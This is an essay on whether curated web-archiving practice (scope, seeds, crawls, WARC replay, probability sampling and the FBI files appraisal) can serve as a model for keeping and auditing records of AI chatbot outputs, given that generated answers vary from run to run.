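# Curated web archives as a model for keeping and auditing records of AI behaviour

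## How a web archive collection is made, and why it might suit AI systems

Web archiving means copying web pages and keeping the copies so that people can still read them after the originals change or disappear. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (Yorulmazlar, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible by October 2023. Some archiving institutions copy as much of the web as they can. Many libraries and universities instead build curated collections, which are sets of dated copies, called captures, chosen under a stated scope such as a topic, an event or an institution.

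AI chatbots pose a similar record-keeping problem. More and more people get information from them, and their answers can change whenever a provider alters the model or the software around it. Librarians have spent about three decades working out how to keep a usable record of the web, which is also large and unstable. Their methods might work for selecting, keeping and reviewing the output of AI systems. Whether they would depends largely on how a collection is made.

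### Building a collection

In spring 2019, librarians at Michigan State University noticed that hardly anyone was archiving the websites of local election candidates in Michigan. Another library in the state covered the governor and the senators, but the website of a losing candidate for a county board could disappear within weeks. *Web Archiving Local Election and Government Websites* (Ezzo, Busch and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's response, a small project that shows most of the steps in making a web archive collection.

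The work began with the scope, a statement of what belongs in the collection. Masanès (2006), in *Selection for Web Archives*, explains that the criteria can be a subject, a genre, a period or a region of the internet such as the Italian domain. He adds that a written policy reduces personal bias and lets others judge individual choices against it. The Michigan team first planned to cover only the candidates in Ingham County, where the university is. It then discussed the plan with nine outsiders, including political scientists, historians and a participant from local government. They left well over a hundred suggestions on sticky notes and wanted the collection to cover ballot proposals, advocacy groups and meeting minutes as well. The team widened the scope to include local government meetings in the county and the mayors of Detroit and Flint.

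Next, a curator turns the scope into seeds, the web addresses where collecting starts. A seed can be a whole site, one section of it or a single document. Julia Ezzo took the names of candidates and propositions from the county clerk's ballot information and searched for each on Google and Facebook. The team looked up the sites she found in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of old web pages, and gave priority to sites with few, faulty or no captures. In the end, the collection included 110 sites.

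A crawler, which is a program that fetches a page and follows its links to others, then copies the pages. The Michigan team used Archive-It, a subscription service that the Internet Archive launched in 2006. According to *Final Report for Tools for Managing Seed URIs* (Nelson and Weigle, 2015), the subscriber supplies the seeds and sets the depth and frequency of the crawl. Depth is the number of successive links the crawler may follow from a seed. The Library of Congress calls this limit arbitrary because the number of links does not correspond to a site's folder structure. Frequency is how often the crawler returns. The Library of Congress revisits most of its seeds because, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it aims to document how a site changes. The Michigan team scheduled single crawls, most of them between October and December 2019, and ran refined crawls early in 2020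 to fill in missing content.

These settings can matter more than the number of seeds. When Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive, collected pages on the 2019 European elections, it allowed five hops from each seed. One crawl started from 1,865 seeds and processed 79 million addresses on nearly two million hosts. Branco, Basílio and Gomes (2020) concluded in *A transnational crawl of the European Parliamentary Elections 2019* that their configuration was too broad, and they switched off one setting. The final crawl had almost four times as many seeds and the same five-hop limit, but it processed only 6 million addresses on about 20,000 hosts.

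Repeat visits to a seed can capture irrelevant material, because a seed is only an address and its contents can change between visits. *Tools for Managing Seed URIs* (AlNoamany, Weigle and Nelson, 2015) examined the 266 captures of hamdeensabahy.com, an Egyptian politician's site, in a collection on Egypt's revolution and politics. Over 60% were off topic. The site went down because of a database error and again because of financial problems, came back, was hacked and finally lost its domain, while the crawler kept returning on schedule. At that time, according to Nelson and Weigle, the curator's tools could count missing pages and file types but could not detect that a page had gone off topic.

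The crawler's results are stored in the WARC (Web ARChive) format, which has been an international standard since 2009, according to Dublin Core. A WARC file is a series of records, each with a header that gives its date, type and length, followed by a block of content. The Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats* lists eight record types. A "response" record holds what the web server sent back, a "request" record holds what the crawler sent to obtain it, and a "revisit" record indicates that the crawler found material already in the archive. The specification, IIPC's *WARC 1.0*, expressly provides for storing the request information along with the response, so a web archive can preserve both sides of an exchange between two machines.

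To show that page again, an archive needs web replay software, which takes the stored files out of the WARC and reassembles them in a browser. Archive-It's *The stack* explains that the software requests a document from the WARC file and gets the response that the server gave at the time of collection. It does not use the live site. Curators also use replay to check quality. The Michigan team opened its captures, clicked through the links and looked for missing images and videos. Some pages came up blank, and the team repaired what it could by adding seeds or crawling again.

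At the end of the first phase the collection held 65.8 gigabytes. The team described each seed by title, subject, place and rights, and published a guide so that readers could find candidates by office and year. It then archived sites from the 2020 elections, and the two rounds together preserved 187 domains. Ezzo and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the collection. Some sites had gone offline before the student who ran the crawls started work in October 2019. When the team planned a closing crawl after the vote of 3 November 2020, it found many sites already down. Some candidates never had a website, so anyone who wants a full list of candidates must still go to the county clerk.

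### Curated collections and bulk crawling

Curated collections are usually contrasted with bulk crawling, in which software gathers pages on a vast scale and nobody picks them individually. Gold, in *Inside the old church where one trillion webpages are being saved*, reported for CNN in 2025 that the Internet Archive was saving hundreds of millions of pages a day and that its Wayback Machine had just saved its trillionth page. No librarian can check captures at that rate. A curated collection covers less, but readers can look up why items were selected, each item has a description, and the result gets at least some inspection.

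Masanès warns against overstating the difference between curated collections and bulk crawls. A bulk crawler is also selective, because its starting points, time limits and ability to find links determine what it reaches, even if nobody intended the result. A curator who finds seeds through a search engine is in turn influenced by the engine's ranking. Curated collections can also be large. One Archive-It collection on the 2014 primary elections in the United States had 2,380 seeds and 219,084 captures of them, according to *The Many Shapes of Archive-It* (2018). They can also aim to cover a subject comprehensively, as the Library of Congress does with national election campaigns, according to *Exploring special web archives*.

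In practice the two methods complement each other. The Michigan team deactivated several seeds after finding that the Internet Archive already had good captures of them, and focused on the local sites that bulk crawling had mostly missed.

Both methods share a limit that matters a great deal for AI. Crawlers find pages by following links, and the Library of Congress says it cannot collect database content that requires a user to type something in. A chatbot's answer likewise does not exist until somebody types a request.

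### What an exchange with a chatbot consists of

Suppose a resident of Ingham County asks a chatbot who is running for drain commissioner. The screen shows the resident's request and the chatbot's output, but the model has received much more than the request. It usually receives a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that the provider or another company has written for every conversation. It also receives the earlier turns of the conversation, and may receive stored memory, such as a note from last month that the user lives in Lansing, and web pages that a search tool has just fetched. Settings, such as the model version and the degree of randomness in its choice of words, also affect the output. The context is everything that shaped the output apart from the request. The request, context and output together make up one exchange.

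Some of a model's context comes from the software around it. *We need to talk about chatbot privacy*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, distinguishes the core language model from the app that a company builds around it, which handles memory. The app can store past conversations in a condensed numerical form and check whether they are relevant to a new request. Two people who type the same words into the same product may therefore send the model quite different material.

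A chatbot's operator can keep most of this. Simple Chat, a program that lets researchers run experiments with language models, saves every message with its time, the system message, and identifiers for the participant and the conversation, according to *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025). Users of a commercial service see less. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 171,264 conversations from the histories of 613 people on four platforms. The researchers used the platforms' export files to recover the prompts and responses, the calls to a search tool, the system's own search queries, the addresses of the results and the citations in the final answer, but only where the platform exposed each item.

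Most exchanges with AI systems leave no public trace. The answer goes to one account, it has no public address that another page could link to, and the record stays in the provider's logs. Some chatbots, however, let users create a link to a conversation, and a researcher found more than 130,000 such conversations on the Internet Archive, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*. Some of the people who shared them may not have understood that anyone could read them. Researchers also work with released sets of real conversations; *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) uses WildChat, LMSYS Chat and ShareChat. Which conversations outsiders can read therefore depends on who happened to share a link, join a study or use a service whose conversations were later released.

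### Proposals to archive chatbot conversations

Several people have argued that somebody should keep these conversations on purpose, though their reasons differ quite a lot.

*Children of AI* (Spennemann, 2023) proposes a protocol for preserving the chatbot conversations that researchers use in their papers. Academics were publishing papers about ChatGPT that quoted few or no extracts from their conversations, so readers could not check the interpretation. Readers could not reproduce the conversations either, because the same task produces a different response each time. Spennemann concluded that the text of a conversation is raw data, like the readings from an experiment. Under the protocol, the researcher records the model version and the start and end times, saves the full text, and deposits it in a repository or attaches it to the paper. Chatbots also let users regenerate an answer, so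 the researcher must save every version and say which one the paper cites.

Three years later, *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save* (Cohen, 2026) extends the worry to scholarly research done with AI. Scholars' AI tools now combine a model with databases, written instructions and several software agents working at once. Cohen argues that if libraries keep only the finished article, later readers will struggle to find where an error came from. Cohen would like such tools to produce a running record that a university could store with the article, but doubts that a transcript and the model's name would be enough.

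The blog post *AI chatbot conversations should be archived* (2025) takes the ordinary user's point of view. Its author had published a link to a ChatGPT conversation and learned from a reader that the link no longer worked. The post argues that a conversation, including its false starts and corrections, can be a piece of intellectual work in its own right, and that people should be able to export their conversations, cite them by stable identifiers and control how long the provider keeps them. *Preserving AI* (Wiegert, 2025) summarises Thomas Padilla's broader argument that without a record of the AI systems themselves, future scholars will not understand how AI shaped society.

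Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, argues in *Ask Me Twice (Memory in the age of ephemeral AI)* (2026) that as people get more of their information from AI, they lose the ability to refer back to where their understanding of the world came from. The Internet Archive has therefore begun to ask chatbots questions on a schedule and save the answers.

The difference in purpose affects who saves the records. Under the proposals from Spennemann, Cohen and the blog post, a person who was having a conversation anyway would save it, or the tool would. In Graham's project, an outside institution collects answers for the public, which is much closer to what the Michigan librarians did.

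### The argument in five premises

None of these writers explains step by step why a method made for web pages should work for AI systems. The argument below is reconstructed from what web archivists do and what the proposals seem to assume.

1. There is a definite object to capture.
2. A chosen part can stand for the whole.
3. A reader can later examine a capture as it was.
4. A reader can compare captures from different dates.
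5. Someone independent of the provider can make the captures and read them.

If all five hold, an independent institution could collect a chosen set of exchanges, and later readers could learn from it how AI systems behaved and how their behaviour changed.

Each premise corresponds to something in the Michigan project. The librarians could capture a candidate's homepage because it had an address where any visitor could load it. An archive of chatbot behaviour would have to decide whether to keep the output alone, the whole exchange, or something larger, such as the system's tendency to answer in a certain way.

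Selection is worthwhile because a part can stand for the whole. A historian who reads the websites of some county candidates will usually want to draw conclusions about local politics in general. Someone who reads a few thousand of an AI system's exchanges will likewise want to draw conclusions about the system, which produces vastly more.

People can examine archived web pages later using WARC files, which store the captured pages, and web replay, which displays them. For example, a reader can see roughly what a visitor to a candidate's website saw in 2019, whether or not the candidate still pays for the domain. The equivalent for AI might be a transcript, possibly with the context that produced the answer or even the means to run the request again.

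Comparing captures over time requires something that stays fixed between them. In a web archive this is the seed, the address the crawler returns to, so any difference between two captures is a difference in what the server sent. For an archive of AI outputs, the obvious choice is a question repeated in the same words.

In Michigan, it was easy to overlook that the method depended on independence from the candidates, because librarians could open any public page and readers could open the captures without being a candidate or working for one. With AI systems, the provider holds the logs of what real users asked and received, though outsiders can always enter questions of their own.

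An archive could still be useful if only some of the premises held. Suppose a chatbot gave one voter the wrong polling place. To establish that, an archive needs a definite record of the exchange that people can still examine, and an independent reader with access to it. To show that the chatbot often made such mistakes, the archive also needs a representative sample of the chatbot's answers. To show that the mistakes became rarer after an update, it needs comparable captures from before and after the update.

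## Published pages and generated outputs

The first premise is that there is a definite object to capture. The Michigan librarians usually had one. A candidate's homepage existed before anyone requested it. Ten voters who opened it on the same afternoon would normally have read the same biography and promises, and a crawler would have copied the same text. Publication, in this sense, means fixing an item and then offering it to many readers.

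Unlike a published page, a chatbot's answer does not exist until someone requests it. The model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, given the request and its context, and the software draws one of them. The next person who types the same question gets another draw, which may produce a different answer. An archivist can save an answer, but it is less clear what the saved text is a copy of.

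### How a model draws an answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain the process step by step. The model first gives a raw score to every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

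Here zᵢ is the raw score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates. Hydari and Iqbal use a toy customer-service system with four possible next tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Each row below uses the same scores with a different temperature.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
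|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The software picks a token by generating a number between 0 and 1 and checking which token's share of that interval it falls in. At a temperature of 1, it picks a token other than the most probable one more than a third of the time. The software then appends the chosen token to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again, so one early difference can affect everything that follows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token continuations, though nearly all of them are very improbable.

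Hydari and Iqbal point out that a random draw can be repeatable. An algorithm generates the random numbers, so anyone who restores its starting state and uses the same model, context, settings and computing conditions will get the same text again. An outside archivist using a commercial chatbot controls hardly any of these.

### Variation at temperature zero

The same request often gets different answers even when the temperature is set to zero. At that setting, the software takes the highest-scoring token each time instead of picking one at random, so the answers should be the same.

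In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test of Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company's researchers gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

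The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens have almost the same score, the difference in rounding can reverse their ranking. The answer one person gets can therefore depend on how busy the service is.

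Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new code was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the better version of it took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, against 26 seconds normally. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) used this work to add a deterministic mode to SGLang, an open-source program for running models. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that operators have to switch that mode on. Its experiments also sent every request alone, to rule out the effect of other users, and outputs could still differ depending on whether the server reused stored calculations from an earlier request.

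Temperature zero is often unavailable. The public web pages of the big chatbots don't let users set the temperature, and *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that the setting has no effect on OpenAI's or DeepSeek's reasoning models.

Rounding will rarely change the next word of an answer when the model gives that word a probability close to 1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the numerical variation across several models and types of chip, and found it negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

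### How much answers vary in practice

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured how much the outputs of two small models varied when the same prompt was repeated. Nicholson calls this variation "drift", a word that usually means change over time. The models were gpt-4o-mini, accessed through OpenAI's API, and llama3.1-8b, run on a local machine. The prompts fell into five categories, ranging from loose requests for advice to instructions with strict conditions. Nicholson ran a main set of 100 prompts 30 times each and a smaller set of 25 prompts 20 times each, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

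The main measure was the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs. At temperature zero, it averaged 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. At temperature 0.7, it was 0.99 for both, so almost every run produced a different text. Small changes to the prompt, such as synonyms, raised the averages at temperature zero to 0.57 and 0.27.

A model that repeated itself perfectly would still have a fraction of distinct texts between 0.03 and 0.05, because its 20 or 30 runs would produce one distinct text. The figure for llama3.1-8b therefore means two or three versions of an answer. The fraction doesn't measure the chance that a second run gives a new answer, though Nicholson treats it as roughly that. For example, thirty runs could yield seven texts, one of which appeared 24 times. The fraction also counts a moved comma the same as a changed fact, as Nicholson acknowledges.

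In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions that call for a list to the public web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. In July 2026, they asked each service every question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, collecting 60,000 answers. Fewer than one in a thousand pairs of answers to the same request had identical text. The first item listed differed in 32% of pairs, and such changes in content matter more to an archive than changes in wording. Updates to the services are unlikely to explain the differences, because the 50 repeats usually took less than ten minutes and answers collected further apart in time were no less alike.

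Answers to some questions varied much less than answers to others. In about a quarter of the combinations of question, service and country, all 50 answers put the same item first. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never listed it and gave the same three other sports in every answer. A single capture from each service would have recorded that disagreement correctly.

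Other studies also found fairly stable answers. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score presidential actions on a scale with positive and negative values. Two runs on the same day gave scores of opposite sign in under 1% of cases for the Claude models and almost 4% for Gemini. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) counted the brands that three models recommended in reply to 250 questions, with five runs each. Differences between model-question combinations accounted for 83.8% of the variance, and noise between runs accounted for the other 16.2%. One run of each question could therefore be enough to find which questions attract long lists of brands. A coarse measure over many questions can be reliable despite variation that would undermine a claim about one particular answer.

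### The same question from two people

So far the request and the context have stayed the same between runs. In ordinary use the context differs from person to person, partly because of stored memory.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users who had donated their histories. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request to remember something, and ChatGPT created the other 96% without one. The researchers classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data, as European data protection law defines it, and 52% as containing psychological information. One entry records a user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions.

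If that user asks whether to accept a job offer and the software adds the note to the context, the answer comes from a different distribution than it would if a stranger asked. Dash and colleagues examined what ChatGPT stored but did not test how much the stored material changed later answers, so the size of the effect remains an open question.

Researchers often remove the personal context when they collect answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, for example, collected answers without logging in. This makes runs comparable, but it captures the answers a user without a history would get, and a regular user may get different ones.

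A chatbot's responses can also differ between its app and its API, so a capture labelled only "ChatGPT" or "Claude" would be ambiguous. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots, asking each question 100 times through the web app and 100 times through the API. They recorded whether the chatbot answered directly or refused, deflected or gave a generic safety message. For the questions that clinicians had rated high-risk, 80% of API responses were direct, compared with 48% in the apps. The apps may add instructions and filters that the API lacks.

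### What one capture can establish

A single capture can miss an error that an AI system makes only some of the time. When Cantor and colleagues put one of their high-risk questions to ChatGPT's app 100 times, it answered directly 30 times. If a direct answer to this question is an error and the true rate is 30%, an archivist who asks once has a 70% chance of missing the error and may conclude that the app handles the question safely.

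If runs are independent and each has probability p of containing the error, the chance that n captures all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 30%, three captures all miss it 34% of the time (0.7³) and ten all miss it 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Detecting rarer errors takes far more captures. If an error appears in 1% of answers, 100 captures will all miss it about 37% of the time.

An archivist who happens to capture the error on the first attempt can also go wrong, by assuming that the app usually answers this way. A single capture proves only that the system could produce this output in that context on that date. It is weak evidence of how often the system does so.

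One capture is enough for some purposes. The voter who was sent to the wrong polling place can base a complaint on a single trustworthy record, even if another voter might have received the right address. But for describing a system's general behaviour, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-generated search answers on Reddit, recommends studying the distribution of what the system repeatedly retrieves instead of a single answer.

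The number of captures needed varies a lot. On 15 of the 30 suicide-related questions, ChatGPT's app either answered directly in all 100 runs or never did, so one capture would have given the right impression. It is hard to know in advance which questions will get such stable answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues coded the topic, language, source and other features of their questions, but together these explained only about a fifth of the differences in stability between questions. Questions the researchers wrote themselves got steadier answers than questions from existing collections, including one of real chatbot conversations. An archivist who writes their own test questions may therefore underestimate how much answers vary in ordinary use.

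### Web pages are often generated too

A web archivist could object that this contrast relies on unusually simple web pages. Many sites assemble a page only when someone requests it and adjust it to the visitor's location, account or past behaviour. *The Web and Digital Humanities* (Brügger and Finnemann, 2013) already described pages with different versions for different users.

Brügger and Finnemann also question whether an archived page is a copy at all. They call it a "reborn, unique and deficient version" of what was online, "reborn" because it takes its archived form only through the act of archiving. The archivist decides which parts of a site to collect, which software to use and how to handle updates that happen during the crawl. A page may be collected several days before a page it links to, so the archived site may combine parts that were never online together. Pieces go missing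 without any record, and usually nobody can check for them because the live site has since changed.

A serious objection is that if historians can work with captures like these, an archive of AI outputs shouldn't have to meet a higher standard. The objection shows that "a fixed page, faithfully copied" describes much web archiving poorly, but it works better for some kinds of page than for others.

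A personalised news page may show two subscribers different stories in a different order, even if they open it at the same time, much as a chatbot may give two users different answers. But journalists wrote the stories before either subscriber opened the page, so an archive can collect each story from its own address, even if it loses the record of who saw which ones.

A search results page is closer to a chatbot's output, because it doesn't exist until somebody types a query. Earlier studies that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues cite found that these pages vary with time, location, personalisation and the search engine's infrastructure. But the example doesn't support the objection much, because Brügger and Finnemann list search results among the things that users of web archives usually have to do without. Web archivists have dealt with generated pages partly by leaving out the ones most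 like a chatbot's answers. Search results do mostly link to pages that exist independently of the query, though, and an archive can try to collect those.

Unlike a published page, an AI summary above the search results doesn't exist as finished text before the search, and knowing its sources isn't enough to recover it. *Ask Again* offers some evidence from ChatGPT. It compared answers that had used the same search query and cited the same sites, and found that their lists had an average similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical. The sources can vary too. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different ones, and it cites similar inconsistency in Google's AI Overviews. An archivist who captures such a summary has recorded only one of the possible versions, although it appears on what looks like an ordinary web page.

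A text is published when someone has put it in a fixed form and offered it to many people, whoever or whatever wrote it. A chatbot conversation therefore becomes a publication when the user shares it by link. Everyone who follows the link can read the same text, and a crawler can copy it, as the Internet Archive's large stock of such chats shows. An AI search summary would also become a publication if the search company stored it and served it to everyone who typed the query. A capture of a shared chat is as good a record of that conversation as a capture of a candidate's homepage is of the homepage. As evidence about the chatbot, however, it is only one sample of the output, and one that somebody had a reason to share.

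The hardest case is an agent, a system in which a model's output triggers actions such as searching a site, filling in a form or placing an order. Hydari and Iqbal describe a support agent for which a difference of a few tokens determines whether it looks up a customer's order or escalates the case to a human. Each action's result becomes part of the context for the next, so two runs can diverge further at each step. The site may also change between runs, possibly because of the agent itself, for instance if it buys the last ticket. A web archive might hold the page from before and after the purchase, but a crawler can't capture the purchase afterwards, so there will be no record of that event unless someone made one at the time.

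These cases suggest that several apparent differences between web pages and AI outputs are matters of degree. Web pages also depend on who requests them, and a website can show visitors different versions at random. Captures of web pages are also incomplete and partly shaped by an archivist's choices.

A published page differs in kind from a freshly generated output because its text existed before the archivist requested it. A capture of the page is a copy, however imperfect, of something other people could also have read, so a second archivist who reached the page in time could check the first one's work. A generated output can't be checked this way, because a second archivist who asks the same question gets another output. If the two outputs differ, that doesn't show that the first capture was wrong or that the system has changed.

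The first premise therefore holds for individual exchanges, which are definite objects that an archive can keep, but not in the same way for a system's behaviour. Each request and context has its own distribution of possible outputs, which an archive can only estimate from many captures.

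## Selecting by judgement and sampling by chance

The second premise is that a selected part can represent the whole. How well an archive's captures do this depends on the selection method.

In judgement selection, a person picks items because they look important, typical or exceptional, as the Michigan librarians did when choosing websites. In a probability sample, items are picked at random, and each has a known, nonzero probability of being included. People call the results of both methods "representative", which causes much confusion.

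### Four meanings of "representative"

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller traced the word "representative" through different literatures in a series of papers that included *Representative Sampling, III* (1979). They found that writers used it in quite different senses, at least four of which matter for an archive.

Suppose a chatbot has received 1,000 requests, of which 900 ask for help with writing, 90 concern health and 10 concern elections. If "representative" means typical, a single writing request is enough. If it means covering the variety, the archive needs at least one request of each kind. If it means a miniature of the whole, a set of 100 should contain 90 writing requests, 9 on health and 1 on elections. Finally, it can mean that the requests were drawn at random, so that nobody's preferences affected the selection. A random draw of 100 requests will match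 the proportions of the whole on average, but about a third of such draws will contain no election requests.

In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær told the International Statistical Institute that a "partial investigation" could replace a full count if the part reflected the whole population in miniature. Kiær called this the "representative method", according to Statistics Canada's *The First Controversy*. The method still required someone to decide which features of the population the miniature should reproduce.

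Neyman (1934) compared this kind of purposive selection with random sampling, and one of its cases resembles an archivist's problem. The Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose which of the 1921 census returns to keep when the rest were cleared to make room for the next census. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts that together came close to the national average on seven characteristics. The chosen districts often differed from the country as a whole on characteristics that had not been used for matching.

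Purposive selection still has defenders. *Sample representation in the social sciences* argues for the older idea that a sample is representative if it is balanced on all relevant features. That seems right, within limits, but such balance is hard to achieve by judgement. An archivist of AI outputs would have to know which features of a request affect the behaviour under study and how common each feature is among all requests. The main advantage of a chance draw is that it requires neither piece of knowledge.

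### Sampling and selecting from case files

Archivists faced this choice long before the web, because governments open a separate file for each pension claim, immigrant or criminal suspect. Cook (1991), in *Many are called, but few are chosen*, estimates that a modern government produces tens of millions of case files a year. Most are routine, a few matter a great deal, and many contain personal information. A chatbot provider's logs are similar in all three respects.

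For a long time archivists used "sampling" for almost any decision to keep less than everything. The dictionary of the Society of American Archivists quotes a 1984 complaint that the word could mean either picking out the most significant files or drawing a small portion statistically. The archivist Felix Hull tried to sort out the terms in a 1981 study for UNESCO. Walne (1990) reprinted the study's guidelines in *Selected guidelines for the management of records and archives*. Hull asked whether archivists wanted "the ordinary or the extraordinary" in their samples. Methods that preserve ordinary records well tend to lose extraordinary ones, and vice versa.

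Cook reserves the word "sample" for probability samples and calls everything else selection. Exemplary selection keeps every file that meets a plain factual criterion, such as all files that went to appeal. Exceptional selection keeps individual files because they are famous, controversial or set a precedent. An archivist may also keep one or two files just to show what forms an office used. Cook warns that selection intentionally distorts the whole, so nobody should use selected files to reconstruct it.

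Selecting files by the first letter of a surname looks like sampling but is not. In the 1980s the National Archives of Canada kept files on people whose surnames began with F, because an extensive analysis of Canadian surnames had suggested that they were a representative 3.54% of the population. Cook explains why the archives gave up the method. Korean surnames never begin with F, and East Indian and Chinese ones rarely do. The analysis covered only the 1950s to the 1970s and left out class and income. A regional programme in Vancouver or Halifax also had a different ethnic mix from the country as a whole. Hull reports a similar problem in West Germany, where archivists chose the letter H, which works for Germanic names but misses Romance ones.

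An archive of AI outputs could easily make the same mistake. It might keep every conversation that starts between noon and one o'clock in California, which is simple to arrange and looks neutral. But people in other time zones would be asleep or at work then, and they may use the system for different things.

Cook is stricter than necessary in saying that every file in a probability sample must have an equal chance of selection. Statisticians require only that the chances are known and above zero, so an archive may draw more heavily from a small group as long as it records that it did so and later readers correct for it. Yet Cook recommends something similar for a national investment programme with very few Aboriginal participants. The archivist would take a random sample of about 1,400 files from the whole series, then a second random sample of 100 or 200 files from the Aboriginal participants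 alone.

Cook and Hull regarded sampling as a last resort. They wanted the files in any series they sampled to be much alike, and Cook also wanted the series to be complete and numbered. Open-ended series were a serious problem. For example, one part of the Canadian employment department ran thirteen important programmes through 1,000 local offices that disposed of files every year, so ten years of annual sampling would have produced 130,000 samples.

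Much of that difficulty came from the records being on paper. Cook thought electronic records were far easier to sample because each has a unique number, and chatbot logs will probably share this advantage. But their contents vary widely, and the same log may contain a request to shorten an email and a conversation about suicide in the same format. For mixed series, Cook recommends dividing the records into groups and sampling from each.

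Hull and Cook agree that an archivist who wants both typical and notable files should draw the chance sample first and then select notable files from what remains. For example, most files from a British tribunal that heard appeals against military call-up dealt with routine matters, such as a tradesman who wanted more time to put his affairs in order. Archivists took a systematic sample of the whole series and then kept every file on conscientious objectors, of which there were few. If they had removed those files first, the sample would have represented a series with no conscientious objectors.

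### The FBI files

The best-documented attempt to combine the two methods came out of a lawsuit. In 1979 the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, and other plaintiffs argued that the FBI was destroying records without proper authority from the National Archives. As Greene recounts in *Memorandum and Order*, in January 1980 the court barred the FBI from destroying any more files until it had submitted a retention plan for approval.

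Federal archivists had seen very few of the FBI records they were supposed to appraise. When they inspected some files in 1978, they saw only records that FBI staff had picked out, according to a document on the case in the CIA's online reading room. A court order led to an appraisal that *The FBI Records Appraisal* (Bradsher, 1988) calls the most extensive and expensive that federal archivists had carried out.

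The National Archives and Records Service's *Appraisal of the Records of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1981) describes how a team of 17 sampled the FBI's case files to find out what they contained. The FBI had about 25 million files, too many for the team to read, in 214 classes such as kidnapping, bank robbery and domestic security. At headquarters the team aimed for 3,000 files, or about one in 2,000. A proportional sample would have included at most one file from a class of 1,500, so the team took at least 35 from every class of that size or larger, and between 5 and 20 from smaller ones. This roughly doubled the total. If none of the 35 files had historical value, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than a tenth of the files in that class did.

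Within each class, the team picked a random starting point and took files at a fixed interval, so that the sample covered the whole period since 1908. It did the same in field offices, sampling a full range of classes in New York, Washington and Los Angeles and a narrower range in four other cities. Altogether, the archivists examined nearly 18,000 files.

The team also guarded against interference. A computer printed the list of file numbers, and FBI staff did not see it until the morning of the review. Archivists watched the retrieval in the file rooms and locked the files in their own cabinets overnight. If an odd-numbered file was missing, the team took the surviving file with the next higher number, and if an even-numbered file was missing, they took the next lower. This fixed rule meant that nobody could replace an awkward file with a harmless one. However, the FBI concealed some material,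 including informants' names and grand jury testimony, before the archivists read the files.

A reviewer filled in a data sheet for each file and rated its research potential as high, medium, low or none. The results gave a very different picture of the FBI from the one a historian would have got from its famous investigations. Only 26.5% of the files examined had any research potential, though the share among all 25 million could differ because the team drew extra files from small classes. Two-thirds of the files were less than a quarter of an inch thick. The FBI had also opened more criminal files than security files, contrary to what the team thought people might expect.

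Random sampling kept the archivists' expectations from determining which files they read, but the ratings still depended on their judgement of what was valuable. Historians in 2081 may disagree with that judgement.

The team worried that the sample would miss important people and events, so it also made a list of exceptional cases. It asked several hundred history departments, scholars and journalists for suggestions and added cases from its own reading. The appraisal says the list had about 3,000 cases in one place and about 4,000 in another. The team also wrote 12 criteria for recognising exceptional cases not on the list.

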